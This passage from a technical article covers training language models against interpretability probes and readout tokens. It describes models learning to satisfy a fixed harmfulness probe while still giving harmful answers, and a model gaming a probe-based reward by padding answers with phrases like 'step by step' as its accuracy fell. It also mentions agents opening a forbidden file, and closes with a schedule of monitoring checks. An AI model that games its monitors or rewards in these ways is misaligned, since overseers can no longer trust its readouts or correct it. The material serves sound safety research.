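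Threshold drift could explain part of those drops, but not the fall in AUROC that Fel and colleagues found when they trained two models to avoid harmful answers by passing the gradient through a harmfulness probe. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates. In one model it was 0.30 after 400 updates, so the probe tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

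Training against a probe changes behaviour more effectively if the probe is updated during training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe satisfied it completely but kept giving harmful answers. With a continually updated probe, harmfulness fell, although many replies became garbled or evasive. In a separate experiment on honesty under pressure, a model's score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and its replies remained coherent. Newly trained probes could still detect both harmfulness and honesty afterwards.

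The study presents this as evidence against a categorical ban on training with interpretability tools, a practice the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called "the most forbidden technique". The results weaken the claim that such training must hide a property from every later probe. But fitting a new probe takes labelled examples of the fault, which the researchers had and which developers would lack if they were relying on a readout to find faults they can't otherwise recognise.

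### Rewarding, weighting and filtering

Blocking the gradient isn't enough if the readout supplies the whole reward. In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted a probe that recognised correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used its score as the only reward for training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Over 100 steps, the score rose to 0.99 while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, from an earlier checkpoint, every answer came to contain at least three stock features of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had learned to associate this style with correctness.

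Less direct uses of the probe avoided the collapse. In one, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by that of a program that checks the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In another, the program still set the reward, but the model learned only from the four of every eight answers that the probe scored highest. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points in the first and 1.5 in the second, but neither gain was statistically significant. A third use, in which the probe would only reduce noise in the updates, remained theoretical. The largest gain, from 55% to 67%, came without further training, by picking the answer with the highest probe score out of 16. The reward experiments used one tiny model on one task, but their results fit those of Fel and colleagues, whose probe adjusted a reward that also depended on solving the puzzle.

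Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, tested filtering on larger models. They wanted to stop models from padding their reasoning after they had already settled on an answer. To label examples, they cut the reasoning off after each step and made the model answer at once. Every step after the first correct answer counted as padding. A probe learned to recognise such steps and stayed fixed from then on. During reinforcement learning, an answer kept its reward only if its average padding score p̄ was below a threshold τ:

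new reward = r if p̄ < τ, otherwise 0

A GPT-4.1 judge that didn't see the probe's scores rated 49 of 100 coding answers as faithful, meaning free of such padding, after ordinary training and 73 of 100 after filtered training. The difference was smaller when a judge compared answers in pairs. It found the ordinary model's answer more padded in 57% of the coding pairs. A penalty on length shortened the reasoning but increased the padding, as measured by the probe. The filter may have made the model worse at solving problems. The final filtered model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems and the ordinary one solved 21.4%, but this is a difference of four problems and, with one training run per condition, could easily be chance.

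Filtering doesn't always work. When Fel and colleagues removed the attempts that had opened the forbidden file from each update, this prevented the peeking in only one of three runs. This may be because removing an attempt takes away its reward but doesn't penalise it, so a few attempts that the filter misses can still reinforce the behaviour.

Parekh and Goyal also protected their probe by applying it to a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the text that the changing model wrote. Training then can't alter the activations that a given text produces. This method has a serious drawback for a readout token, because the copy's activations can reflect the text and what the original model knew, but not a judgement that exists only in the newly trained model. To check the new model, the researchers fitted a fresh probe to its own activations, which also indicated that padding had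 fallen.

These experiments used probes. A readout token is more vulnerable to further training than a probe, because it is one of the model's own outputs. If the reward depends on the token and the update includes it, reinforcement learning can directly make PASS more likely. Developers should leave the token out of the update, much as they mask wrong answers when they train confidence tokens. If the readout has its own adapter, they should keep that fixed too.

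### A schedule of checks

The results suggest a routine for any model that will go on changing.

1. Before training, store a fixed set of labelled texts, including topics far from the readout's training data, and record the readout's scores. Since the texts don't change, any later change in the scores comes from the model.
2. Train a second readout and keep it out of rewards, filters and the choice of which checkpoint to release. Use different examples and wording for it. A different layer offers little protection, since Fel and colleagues applied their probe at layer 19 and found damage to probes from about layer 6 onwards.
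3. At regular intervals, and after any fine-tuning, record the average score of each class, the AUROC and the catch rate at the old threshold. Quantization calls for a spot check.
4. Fit a fresh probe to the current model's hidden states, with the same labels, and compare it with both readouts.
5. Collect and label some of the model's new answers, because training may have replaced the old faults with others that the fixed set doesn't contain.

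| Old readout | Fresh probe | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, but the old threshold fails | Ranks well | The scores have shifted | Refit the threshold |
| Ranks poorly | Ranks well | The judgement has moved to another direction | Realign or retrain the readout |
| Ranks poorly | Ranks poorly | The judgement is gone, or a linear probe at that layer can't find it | Try other layers and nonlinear probes, and don't rely on the readout meanwhile |
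| Flags fewer new answers, but the reserved readout and human labels show no improvement | Ranks well | Training has taught the model to satisfy the readout | Stop using it in training and return to an earlier checkpoint |

Earlier test results don't apply to a retrained readout, so developers have to repeat the text-only comparisons and the activation swaps before they trust its verdicts again.
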